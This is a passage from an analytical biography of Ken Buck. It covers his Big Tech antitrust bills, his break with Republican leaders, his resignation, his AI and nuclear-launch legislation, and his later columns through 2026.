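On June 11, members of the antitrust subcommittee introduced five bills, each with a Republican co-sponsor (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Release Anti-Monopoly Agenda for "A Stronger Online Economy"*, 2021). Buck had introduced a sixth in May. The Judiciary Committee approved all six on June 23 and 24, in a meeting that lasted 29 hours, according to Lerman's *6 big tech bills clear 1st check*.

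| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote | Buck's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act (H.R. 3843) | Raise government fees on the largest mergers, lower them on small ones and give the antitrust agencies more money | 29–12 | One of five Republicans who voted for it |
| State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act (H.R. 3460) | Let state attorneys general keep their antitrust suits in the court they chose | 34–7 | Author |
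| ACCESS Act (H.R. 3849) | Make platforms let users move their data and connect with competing services | 25–19 | Co-sponsor |
| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act (H.R. 3826) | Stop platforms from buying actual or potential competitors | 23–18 or 24–17 | Original co-sponsor |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act (H.R. 3816) | Ban self-preferencing and other discrimination against businesses that use a platform | 24–20 | Original co-sponsor |
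| Ending Platform Monopolies Act (H.R. 3825) | Impose structural separation where owning a second business creates a conflict of interest | 21–20 | Original co-sponsor; one of two Republicans who voted for it |

Broadband Breakfast's *House Judiciary Committee Clears Six Antitrust Bills Targeting Big Tech Companies* (2021) and Clifford Chance's *House Judiciary Committee Passes Six Antitrust Bills Targeting Tech Platforms* (2021) give different vote totals for H.R. 3826 but the same totals for the other five bills.

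The last four bills in the table applied only to "covered platforms." According to *The Big Tech Antitrust Bills* (Sykes, 2021), a covered platform needed at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States. Its owner's annual sales or market value had to exceed $600 billion, and other businesses had to depend on the platform to reach customers. The drafters reportedly believed that only Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook qualified.

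The nondiscrimination bill, H.R. 3816, would have changed the law most for ordinary business disputes with these companies. In a normal monopolization case, the plaintiff has to prove that the company has monopoly power, which can require extensive expert testimony, and that it used anticompetitive means to exclude rivals. The company can then offer a business justification, and the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Under H.R. 3816, the plaintiff would not have had to prove monopoly power, only that a covered platform had done one of thirteen forbidden things. The company would then have had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that its conduct did not harm competition, was necessary to obey the law or protect privacy, or made consumers better off.

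Several of the thirteen prohibitions matched complaints that Buck had been making since the Boulder hearing. They would have required Apple to let Spotify link to its own website, where Spotify pays no commission, and to give Tile access to the iPhone on the same terms as Apple's own tracking products. They would also have barred Amazon from using its sellers' data to support its own products.

Opponents replied that many of the forbidden practices are harmless. A phone maker that preinstalls its own map app favors itself, for example, but many customers are glad to have the app. The defense for conduct that benefits consumers, which the committee added during the debate, partly answers this objection. But a company would have had to meet a high standard of proof to use the defense, so it might have dropped some useful features to avoid the risk.

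### How far Buck had moved

Buck told the House Judiciary Committee that the package was "a scalpel, not a chain saw," according to the transcript, *Markup of H.R. 3843, the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2021* (2021). He had used the same image in *The Third Way*, but there the chainsaw stood for regulation, and he had opposed both nondiscrimination rules and structural separation, which he was now co-sponsoring.

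Buck had also become more willing to restrict mergers. In 2020 he had feared that a presumption against the platforms' acquisitions would deter startup investors. H.R. 3826 came very close to such a presumption, since it required the buyer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a purchase would neither remove a competitor nor strengthen the buyer's position. An amendment exempted deals under $50 million, which would have preserved the market for very small startups. The exemption would not have covered a deal as large as Facebook's purchase of Instagram for about $1 billion.

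In April 2022, Buck told ProMarket that the nondiscrimination bill had "the greatest impact and viability," while structural separation would have an impact but could not pass. He also said that "a whole lot of things" needed to happen before anyone broke up a platform, a considerable retreat from what he had said at CPAC.

These are sensible reasons to prefer one bill to another, but they do not answer his 2020 objection that a nondiscrimination rule would leave the government to decide what equal treatment means. He came closest to addressing it when he predicted that things would reach "a good place" after several years of litigation over what the bills meant. He seems to have accepted vague rules as long as judges, not a permanent commission, settled their meaning. That is consistent with his dislike of regulators, though the bills also gave the FTC plenty to do.

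### The fight with Jordan and McCarthy

Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the full committee, led the opposition. The day before the committee met, he and Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, published an article urging Republicans to vote no. In the meeting he concentrated on the ACCESS Act, under which the FTC would write technical standards for each platform with help from an advisory committee that included the platform's competitors. The usual open-government rules for such committees would not apply, and courts would have to accept the FTC's findings of fact. Jordan expected the threshold to cover Microsoft, Walmart and Visa before long. He noted that Lina Khan, the new head of the FTC, had worked for the committee's Democrats, and he claimed that she had helped write the bill. David Cicilline, the antitrust subcommittee's Democratic chairman, denied that she had.

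Jordan's specific objections deserved an answer, since Buck himself had warned in 2020 against letting agencies manage the terms of access to a platform. Jordan's complaint that the bills did not break up Big Tech was less persuasive, because one of them would have allowed breakups and he voted against it. His own plan was to remove the companies' legal immunity for what they publish and moderate, make them explain their moderation decisions, and send antitrust cases quickly to the Supreme Court. This plan dealt with censorship more directly than the bills did, but it offered less to a company like Tile.

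The vote on structural separation was the closest. Four Democrats joined 16 Republicans against the bill, and Buck and Matt Gaetz of Florida were the only Republicans to vote for it. Had Buck voted no, it would have failed by 21 to 20. He also helped defeat an amendment by Dan Bishop of North Carolina that would have sent breakup cases to court on a fast track, although he generally preferred judges to agencies. Andy Biggs, who had signed *The Third Way* with Buck and Gaetz, supported the amendment and opposed the bill. But Buck broke with the Democrats to support an unsuccessful attempt to extend the merger bill to platforms that used servers in China.

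Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, also opposed the package, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative Ken Buck defies GOP leadership in charge against Big Tech* (2021). He and Jordan argued that it did nothing about the censorship of conservatives. Buck replied that competition would help with censorship too, and tried to build support elsewhere in the party. In April he had promised to refuse money from the technology companies' political action committees. In July he founded the Freedom From Big Tech Caucus with four other Republicans: Lance Gooden of Texas, Madison Cawthorn of North Carolina, Burgess Owens of Utah and Paul Gosar of Arizona. CBS News' *Colorado Republican Congressman Ken Buck Launches 'Freedom From Big Tech' Caucus* (2021) lists its aims as antitrust reform, ending censorship, protecting children and opposing China.

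A caucus like this is a voluntary group that can publicize a cause but cannot bring a bill to a vote. Its members also did not always agree on the bills. Owens was the lead Republican on the ACCESS Act, but he voted "present" on the merger bill and did not vote on the structural separation bill.

### Waiting for a floor vote

The alliance with the Democrats showed some strain by September. At a hearing on competition in the wider economy, Buck said he was "baffled" about which bills the subcommittee meant to take up. He suggested Congress would do better to examine the Biden administration's spending, according to The Washington Times (2021). In November, according to Bill Sponsor's *H. Res. 823* (2021), he introduced a resolution to bring his venue bill to the floor. Members of the minority use such resolutions to start a discharge petition, which forces a vote if a majority of the House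 signs it.

In August 2021 Buck and Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, had also introduced the House version of the Open App Markets Act. It would have required Apple and Google to let people install apps outside their official stores and let developers use other payment systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Senate version 20 to 2 in February 2022, two weeks after approving its own nondiscrimination bill 16 to 6. In March the Justice Department endorsed the nondiscrimination bill, which Buck called "a huge step forward" in Vote Smart's *Buck Announces DOJ Support for Bill to Protect Digital Competition*.

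Buck had some grounds for optimism in April, when he predicted that Congress would pass three major antitrust bills before its August recess. The Washington Times (2022) reported that by June he was complaining about "a system of government that sits on six bills for a year." Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who sponsored the nondiscrimination bill in the Senate, said it had gone through more than 100 changes since the original House version. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had promised her a vote only once the bill had the 60 votes it needed, which in an evenly split Senate meant winning over at least ten Republicans.

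None of the six bills had become law by the end of August. The Senate had passed a version of Buck's venue bill in June, according to ProPublica's *State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act of 2021* (2021), but did not vote on either of the bills that would have restrained the platforms directly.

### What became law

On September 29, 2022, the House passed the merger-fee bill 242 to 184. By then it included Buck's venue bill and a requirement that merging companies disclose subsidies from hostile governments such as China's. Buck and 38 other Republicans voted for it. Congress then put all three measures into the year-end spending act, which President Biden signed on December 29.

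The fee for a merger of $5 billion or more rose from $280,000 to $2.25 million, and the lowest fee fell from $45,000 to $30,000. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had told the committee in 2021 that the Congressional Budget Office expected the change to raise another $135 million in its first year. This was the part of *The Third Way* that Buck had supported without reservation.

The venue law addressed a difference in how federal and state antitrust suits were treated. A panel of federal judges can gather similar lawsuits from around the country into one court for the stages before trial. Longmont Leader's *Ken Buck creates bill to keep state antitrust enforcement* (2021) explains that antitrust suits by the federal government were exempt from this, but suits by states were not. Google had used the process to get a case by Texas and other states moved out of Texas. It asked for California,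 but the panel chose New York. After the law passed, the panel sent the case back to Texas in 2023.

Neither the other four bills nor the Open App Markets Act reached the floor of either chamber. The House committee filed its formal report on the nondiscrimination bill on December 21, 2022, a year and a half after approving it, according to Plural's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2021). The report made the bill eligible for a vote, but less than two weeks remained in that Congress. Buck had helped give antitrust enforcers more money and states more control over their cases, but the law on what a dominant platform may do did not change.

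### Why the larger bills failed

Buck's explanation for why Congress had done so little about antitrust changed over time. When ProMarket asked him in 2022, he rubbed his thumb over his index finger, meaning money. In January 2023 he told The Washington Times that both chambers had the votes and that Biden had been "silent," although Biden's Justice Department had endorsed the main bill. By April 2024 he was putting most of the blame on congressional leaders. He told Axios that the bills would have reached the floor if Schumer and Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, had been on board, and that McCarthy and Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, had not supported them either. He said lobbyists had enormous influence, but leaders could have overcome it.

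Leaders control what comes to the floor, so in a narrow sense he must be right. But Pelosi's position was hard to read. Bartz (2021) reported in *U.S. panel votes yes on 'break 'em up' antitrust bill* that she spoke favorably of the package in June 2021, and Lerman reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had called her to warn that it would harm innovation. In *Rep. Ken Buck (R-CO) Speaks Out On Reining in Big Tech*, Greenwald criticized ordinary members as well as leaders. He wrote that Republicans denounced the companies on television while obstructing the bills, and that key members of both parties seemed devoted to protecting the companies.

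Members who opposed the package said that it was badly drafted. After the committee votes, five Californians from both parties, including Lofgren and Issa, said in a statement that the text was "not close to ready" for the floor. They asked why the package covered only four companies and no foreign ones. Many technology companies are based in California, which gave these members a local interest in the outcome but does not invalidate their questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), which also opposed the bills, predicted that Democratic objections would make them "a heavy lift" in the full House.

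Buck's claim that there was enough support cannot be checked, because the votes were never held. The 2022 vote on merger fees gives some reason to doubt it, at least for the House. The merger fee measure was the mildest part of the package, and it would still have failed if 29 supporters had switched sides. The nondiscrimination bill had attracted more opposition in committee, so a majority for it was possible but far from assured. Leaders who are unsure of winning have a good reason to avoid a vote that divides their party. The companies' lobbying helped create that uncertainty, so Buck probably distinguished too sharply between the leaders' role and the lobbyists'.

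### Losing the subcommittee

Republicans took over the House in January 2023, and Buck said he would be honored to lead the antitrust subcommittee. He told The Washington Times he would define success as "six Googles and eight Facebooks and seven Amazons." Jordan, the new chairman of the full committee, passed him over for Thomas Massie. The panel was also renamed the Subcommittee on the Administrative State, Regulatory Reform, and Antitrust, which put government power ahead of corporate power.

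Buck and Cicilline founded a bipartisan Antitrust Caucus that year. It could keep interested members in touch but could not summon witnesses or approve bills. Cicilline left Congress at the end of May. The next year, Buck told Axios that Massie was "not a proponent" of government involvement in competition policy. He also rejected his Republican colleagues' attacks on Khan, saying their approach was meant to win elections rather than improve the market.

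### Artificial intelligence

Buck's work on AI was a much smaller part of his record. In April 2023 he joined three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, in introducing a bill to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons. Markey's Senate version, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected or engaged targets for one, without "meaningful human control." The bill defined this as human control over selecting and engaging targets and over the time, place and manner of use. Following a Pentagon directive, it defined an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

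The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. An administration could change that policy on its own, but repealing the bill's funding ban would have required Congress. Unlike the ban, the policy also covered the information that reaches the president, so it applied to an AI system that might report a false attack. Buck said that human beings, "not machines," should have "the final say," according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023).

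The bill never received a vote, and AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists it as defunct. In December 2024, after Buck had left office, Congress included a weaker provision in its annual defense act. The provision stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it did not ban any spending.

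In June 2023 Buck also joined Lieu and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, in proposing the National AI Commission Act. It would have created a 20-member commission, half chosen by each party, to recommend how the government should regulate AI. The bill died in committee.

Buck told Axios in April 2024 that some regulation of AI was necessary and that Congress should not repeat the mistakes it had made with the internet. In the same interview he complained that Congress had left judges to apply century-old laws to technology that changes every day, though he did not list the mistakes he meant.

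## The break with Republican leaders, resignation and commentary

Buck's alliance with Democrats on antitrust was an exception in a very conservative record. He belonged to the Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservative House Republicans, and consistently ranked as the most conservative member of Colorado's delegation, according to *Republicans Endorsing Democrat Phil Weiser for Governor* (Woodruff, 2026). He won each of his four re-elections with at least 60% of the vote.

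### A conservative record

In March 2020 Buck was one of two House members to oppose $8.3 billion in emergency aid for the COVID-19 pandemic, and he also opposed the larger relief bill that passed 363 to 40 that month. In April 2023 he was one of four Republicans who voted against their own leaders' bill to raise the government's borrowing limit in return for spending cuts. He wrote in The Washington Times that if such "modest spending reductions" were the best the party could do, Americans might wonder "what the point of a Republican majority in the House is." Later that spring he and 70 other Republicans voted against the compromise that McCarthy reached with President Biden.

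Buck voted for the 2017 tax cuts, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to add about $1.9 trillion to deficits over eleven years. He objected more to spending than to borrowing.

Buck was predictably conservative on social questions. He opposed gun control and voted against a 2022 bill to protect same-sex marriage in federal law. He argued that the Equality Act, a 2021 bill against discrimination, would force doctors to treat gay and transgender patients despite religious objections, and compared this to making Jewish doctors treat Nazis. He was less predictable on war and surveillance. He voted to repeal the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq and to withdraw American troops from Syria. When the House debated a surveillance bill in 2020, he moved to rename it the "Federal Initiative to Spy on Americans (FISA) Act," and 35 members voted for the change.

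His first book from his time in Congress, *Drain the Swamp* (2017), was partly an attack on his own party's leaders. He described how they expected members to raise money for the party in return for committee seats, with the most powerful committees costing the most. That July he wrote a newspaper op-ed declaring the party dead. The liberal blog Colorado Pols responded with "Rep. Ken Buck to the rescue!" in *Ken Buck Says the Republican Party is Dead* (2017).

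Buck was not yet a critic of Donald Trump in December 2019. As the House was impeaching Trump for the first time, Buck told a Greeley radio station that the process had shown "there really is a deep state." Buck, who had himself spent about fifteen years as a federal employee, promised to look "very hard" at federal employees' pay raises and senior bureaucrats' job security, as Salzman (2019) reported in *Ken Buck Says Impeachment Proves Existence of Deep State*.

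### The state party and the Bremer call

Colorado Republicans elected Buck chairman of the state party in March 2019, and he held the post for two years while serving in Congress. The worst controversy of his term concerned a state senate primary. David Stiver, an activist, had won 24% of the vote among Republicans in his district and needed 30% to qualify for the ballot, but the party's central committee decided to put him on it.

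On a conference call, Buck asked Eli Bremer, the local party official responsible for the paperwork, whether he understood the committee's order and would carry it out. Bremer answered that the committee was requiring him "to sign a false affidavit to the state," and that he would ask a lawyer whether he risked a misdemeanor charge. Buck again asked Bremer whether he understood that it was an order. The Denver Post published a recording of the call on May 6, 2020.

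Buck told the newspaper that party committees in Colorado traditionally made such decisions and that the pandemic had made the contest unfair. He denied asking Bremer to commit fraud. He said he had only asked whether Bremer understood the committee's decision and was willing to follow it, and that he had no personal stake in the outcome.

Bremer's objection stands even though the pandemic may well have made the contest unfair. A committee can call for a new vote or ask a court for help, but it cannot report 24% as 30%, and Bremer would have had to swear to the higher figure. He said his party was for the rule of law "except when it applies to us." Buck later made a similar criticism of other Republicans.

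### The 2020 election

In December 2020 Texas asked the US Supreme Court to stop Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin from using their election results to appoint presidential electors. Biden had won all four. Buck and 125 other House Republicans signed a brief supporting Texas. The court refused to hear the case because Texas had no legal stake in how other states ran their elections.

A few weeks later, many of the same Republicans prepared to object to Biden's electoral votes in Congress, but Buck declined to join them. He and six others, including Thomas Massie, explained why in a joint letter. They gave credence to Trump's false allegations of fraud, but said that the Constitution leaves the choice of electors to the states and gives Congress no power to change the result. They also argued that Republicans had a partisan reason not to weaken the Electoral College, since the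 party had won the national popular vote only once in 32 years.

Someone who thinks courts, not Congress, should settle disputed elections could sign both documents. But the letter's main argument still counts against the lawsuit, because Texas was trying to override four other states' choices.

Buck moved further from Trump after that. In a 2021 interview with Kara Swisher of The New York Times, he distanced himself from the claim that Trump had won. When House Republicans removed Liz Cheney from their leadership that May for rejecting the same claim, Buck compared this to "cancel culture" and warned that it would drive away voters who agreed with her. Cheney's father had given Buck his first job in Washington. In August 2023, a Georgia grand jury indicted Trump for trying to overturn the state's election result. Other Freedom Caucus members accused law enforcement of targeting Trump, but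 Buck said he trusted the legal process.

### Two Speakers and two impeachments

In September 2023 McCarthy, by then Speaker, opened an impeachment inquiry into President Biden over his son Hunter's business dealings. Buck said Republicans lacked the evidence to justify it and were relying on "imagined history," but in December he voted to formally authorize it. This left him open to the charge of inconsistency, since he had objected in September to starting the inquiry at all, although the vote authorized only an investigation and a formal inquiry puts a committee in a stronger position to enforce its subpoenas.

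On October 3 he and seven other Republicans joined the Democrats to remove McCarthy as Speaker. Buck's main reason was that McCarthy had broken his promises on spending. The two had also been on opposite sides of the fight over the technology bills, but the spending complaint fits how Buck had voted for years.

The leading candidates to replace McCarthy were Steve Scalise of Louisiana and Jim Jordan, both of whom had voted against certifying Biden's victory. Buck asked each of them whether the 2020 election had been legitimate. He told reporters that neither would answer, and he voted "present" when Republicans met to choose a nominee. Scalise won the nomination but could not unite the party, and Jordan became the nominee instead. Buck was one of 20 Republicans who voted for someone other than Jordan on the first ballot in the full House, and he never voted for Jordan. He said afterwards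 that he had received death threats and that a landlord angry about his votes had evicted him from an office in Colorado.

He then voted for Mike Johnson of Louisiana, who had also opposed certifying the election and had collected the signatures for the brief in the Texas case. Buck called Johnson's actions mistakes, but said they did not disqualify him and were less serious than what Jordan had done. He added that the House needed a Speaker to pass legislation again.

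Critics saw an about-face. Johnson did differ from Jordan, whom the House committee that investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol had called a significant player in Trump's efforts to stay in power. Disqualifying Johnson over a brief that Buck himself had signed would also have been awkward. Buck's argument that the House needed to get back to work was weaker, because he had helped to create the vacancy. He had tested Scalise and Jordan on whether they would say that Biden had won, but by the end of October he had dropped that test.

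Buck was more consistent about Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, whom Republicans wanted to impeach over his handling of the Mexican border. Buck considered this a policy dispute. The Constitution reserves impeachment for treason, bribery and "other high crimes and misdemeanors," and in his view even bad administration did not qualify. He and two other Republicans, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin and Tom McClintock of California, voted no on February 6, 2024. The House tied at 215, which defeated the motion, and a fourth Republican then switched to no so that he could ask for another vote. The impeachment passed a week later by a single vote, with Buck, Gallagher and McClintock still opposed.

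### Leaving Congress

Buck announced on November 1, 2023, that he would not run again. He spent most of a three-minute video criticizing his party. "Too many Republican leaders are lying to America," he said. He objected to their claims that Trump had won the 2020 election, that the January 6 attack was an "unguided tour," and that the prosecutions that followed were political. He accused Republicans of being fixated on "retribution and vengeance for contrived injustices of the past."

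Trump replied on Truth Social, his social media site, that Buck was "a weak and ineffective Super RINO," meaning a Republican in name only. He said Buck knew he could not beat Trump's supporters in a primary and was auditioning for a job at CNN or MSNBC. Lauren Boebert, a Republican who had nearly lost her seat in western Colorado in 2022, announced in December that she would run in Buck's safer district.

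On March 12, 2024, Buck said that he would leave the House in ten days instead of serving until his term ended the following January. He called the past year the worst of his nine in Congress, but said he was leaving because there was "a job to do out there." His departure reduced the Republican majority to 218 seats against 213, so the party could lose only two votes on any bill that all the Democrats opposed.

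Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, set the special election for June 25, the same day as the primaries for the next full term. Boebert would have had to resign her own seat to serve out the rest of Buck's term. She called his resignation a gift to the "uniparty," a term for politicians of both parties who supposedly work together, and alleged a backroom deal to rig the race against her, but offered no evidence. Greg Lopez, a Republican and former mayor of Parker who had promised not to seek the full term, won the special election with about 58% of the vote. Boebert still won the primary that day and the seat in November.

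The Freedom Caucus ejected Buck a few days before his planned departure from Congress, citing differences on "major issues." He had rejected its claims about the 2020 election and opposed its impeachment votes.

On March 22, his last day, Buck signed discharge petitions to force votes on military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which Johnson had kept off the floor. Under House rules, a departing member's signature stays on a petition until a successor takes office, so his would count for three more months. The petitions never got enough signatures, but Johnson brought the aid to a vote in April, and the House passed it.

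### Consultant and columnist

Buck started a consulting business that advises on political strategy for business development and public affairs. *About Ken Buck*, a biography from Creators, the syndicate that distributes his column, says he taught a seminar at the University of Chicago in the fall of 2024. He often appears on cable news, as Trump had predicted, and is a fellow of the Independent Center, a group focused on independent voters. Creators does not name his consulting clients. A list would help readers of his columns, some of which take a side in disputes between companies and regulators, but there is no evidence that a client has influenced them.

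Buck's commentary is mainly about the national debt, which passed $40 trillion in August 2026. In *The $40 Trillion Alarm Bell*, he calculated that interest over the next decade will come to about $60,000 for every American adult. In *We Are Not in a Recession* (2026), he argued that the government could eliminate annual deficits if voters demanded it. He blames both parties, but Democrats more. When Massie lost his primary to a Trump-endorsed challenger in May 2026, Buck praised Massie in *Kentucky's Electoral Lesson* (2026) for voting against Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, which Buck said added more than $4 trillion to the debt.

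Buck described Massie as a friend with whom he had "conspired to cause trouble," and seems to have held no grudge over the subcommittee chairmanship that Jordan gave Massie in 2023. Buck called voting against Republican spending bills Massie's "cardinal sin," but Trump was also hostile to him because of Massie's campaign to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

He is again unreliable with numbers in the same column. He wrote that the Congressional Budget Office expected the debt to reach 120% of the economy by 2030. The office's forecast that February had the debt reaching that level in 2036, and passing its record of 106%, set after the Second World War, in about 2030. He also wrote that the country "paid down" its wartime debt through prudence and growth, not taxes. The debt grew in dollars between 1946 and 1973. It shrank only relative to the economy, with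 help from inflation, and the top income tax rate was at least 70% throughout.

His other main theme is socialism. *Ken Buck*, an archive of his columns in the Wyoming newspaper Cowboy State Daily, includes pieces in which he accuses schools of teaching children to hate capitalism and attacks New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The newspaper also published his columns in favor of continuing DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, and against earmarks, the local projects that members of Congress add to spending bills.

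He has become much gentler with Trump. In *Trump Has Turned Liberals' Big Government Playbook Against Them* (2025), he called the accusation that Trump was a dictator "baseless" and approved of Trump sending the National Guard into Washington. A week later, in a column listed by Creators, he complained that Congress was failing to question Trump's attacks on Venezuelan boats. But in September 2026 he wrote that the real threat to American democracy was "the creep of socialism", not Trump or congressional Republicans. In 2023 he had accused Republican leaders of lying about an election and about an attack on the Capitol. Socialism may worry him more now, but the earlier accusation is still just as serious.

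### Antitrust and AI in the columns

Buck still writes about antitrust, with more sympathy for the companies in at least one case. In 2024 Texas, under Attorney General Ken Paxton, and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the largest asset managers, alleging that they had used their shares in nine coal companies to hold down production. Buck dismissed the case as a conspiracy "without any documented conspiring" in Bloomberg Government's *Paxton Suit Against Blackrock, Vanguard Is All Hat and No Cattle* (2025). Creators distributed the argument again on August 20 as *Paxton's Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). By then a federal judge had allowed most of the suit to go forward.

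The states had also sued under the Clayton Act, which covers stock purchases as well as mergers and does not require proof of a conspiracy. Buck had wanted judges to read that law more broadly, and his venue law makes it easier for states to keep such a suit in the court they choose. The states may still have a weak case, since a fund that owns shares in every coal company does not necessarily control any of them, but the lack of a documented conspiracy would not be enough to defeat it.

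He was harder on Zillow, the real estate website. In *The Deceptive Online Housing Scheme* (2026), he supported a request by Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, for the FTC to investigate how such sites treat homebuyers. A buyer who clicks to contact an agent about a house may reach one who pays Zillow for priority, not the agent selling the house. Zillow can take up to 40% of the resulting commission, according to a lawsuit Buck cited. Cline also alleged that Zillow encourages agents to send buyers to its mortgage business.

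This is close to Buck's old complaint about Apple and Amazon, that a company should not use control of a marketplace to favor its own products. But his reasoning is more conventional here, since he began with Robert Bork, the judge who popularized the consumer welfare standard, and argued that buyers might pay more. He then called these practices "just as egregious" as another allegation against Zillow, that it paid its rival Redfin $100 million to stop competing for apartment advertisements. The comparison goes too far, because paying a competitor to leave a market is among the clearest antitrust violations, while steering customers to a preferred agent or lender may be lawful if the site discloses it properly.

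Buck has written about AI mainly in connection with the federal debt. In *The Real Threat to Young Americans' Jobs Isn't AI* (2026), he accepted that AI would disrupt careers but called federal borrowing the bigger and more immediate danger. He argued that borrowing causes "crowding out," in which investors buy government bonds with money they might otherwise have put into businesses, and interest rates rise. He cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal borrowing reduces private investment by 33 cents, and an Ernst & Young projection that the debt would leave the country with more than a million fewer jobs by 2035.

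Crowding out is a standard concern in economics, but the column does not support the comparison in its title. Buck compared a forecast of jobs lost to debt with surveys of how many people worry about AI, and gave no estimate of the jobs AI might eliminate. A million jobs is also less than 1% of American employment. On October 1, 2026, he wrote of Musk's claim that AI is the only thing that will solve the debt crisis, "I believe he may be right." If AI made the economy grow much faster, tax revenue would rise. That solution would be very different from the spending cuts Buck usually recommends, and it would depend on the technology whose effect on jobs he had played down in July.

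### Endorsing a Democrat

On October 14, 2026, two weeks after that column, Buck endorsed Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, for governor. More than a dozen other Republicans did the same, including Cynthia Coffman, Weiser's predecessor as attorney general. In a video for the campaign, Buck called Weiser honest and hard-working and said he would make sure his administration represented "all views."

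Buck said he had worked with Weiser. Antitrust was an obvious common interest. In December 2020, Weiser, a former dean of the law school where Buck attended the Boulder hearing, helped lead a group of states that sued Google over its search monopoly. Weiser had also just beaten Michael Bennet, Buck's opponent in 2010, in the Democratic primary.

The Republican nominee was Victor Marx, a first-time candidate who ran a Christian ministry in Colorado Springs. Like Buck, both state legislators whom Marx had beaten in the primary declined to endorse him, Woodruff reported. Buck's endorsement was unlikely to decide the race, because Weiser was already the favorite in a state that had elected only one Republican governor in 56 years.
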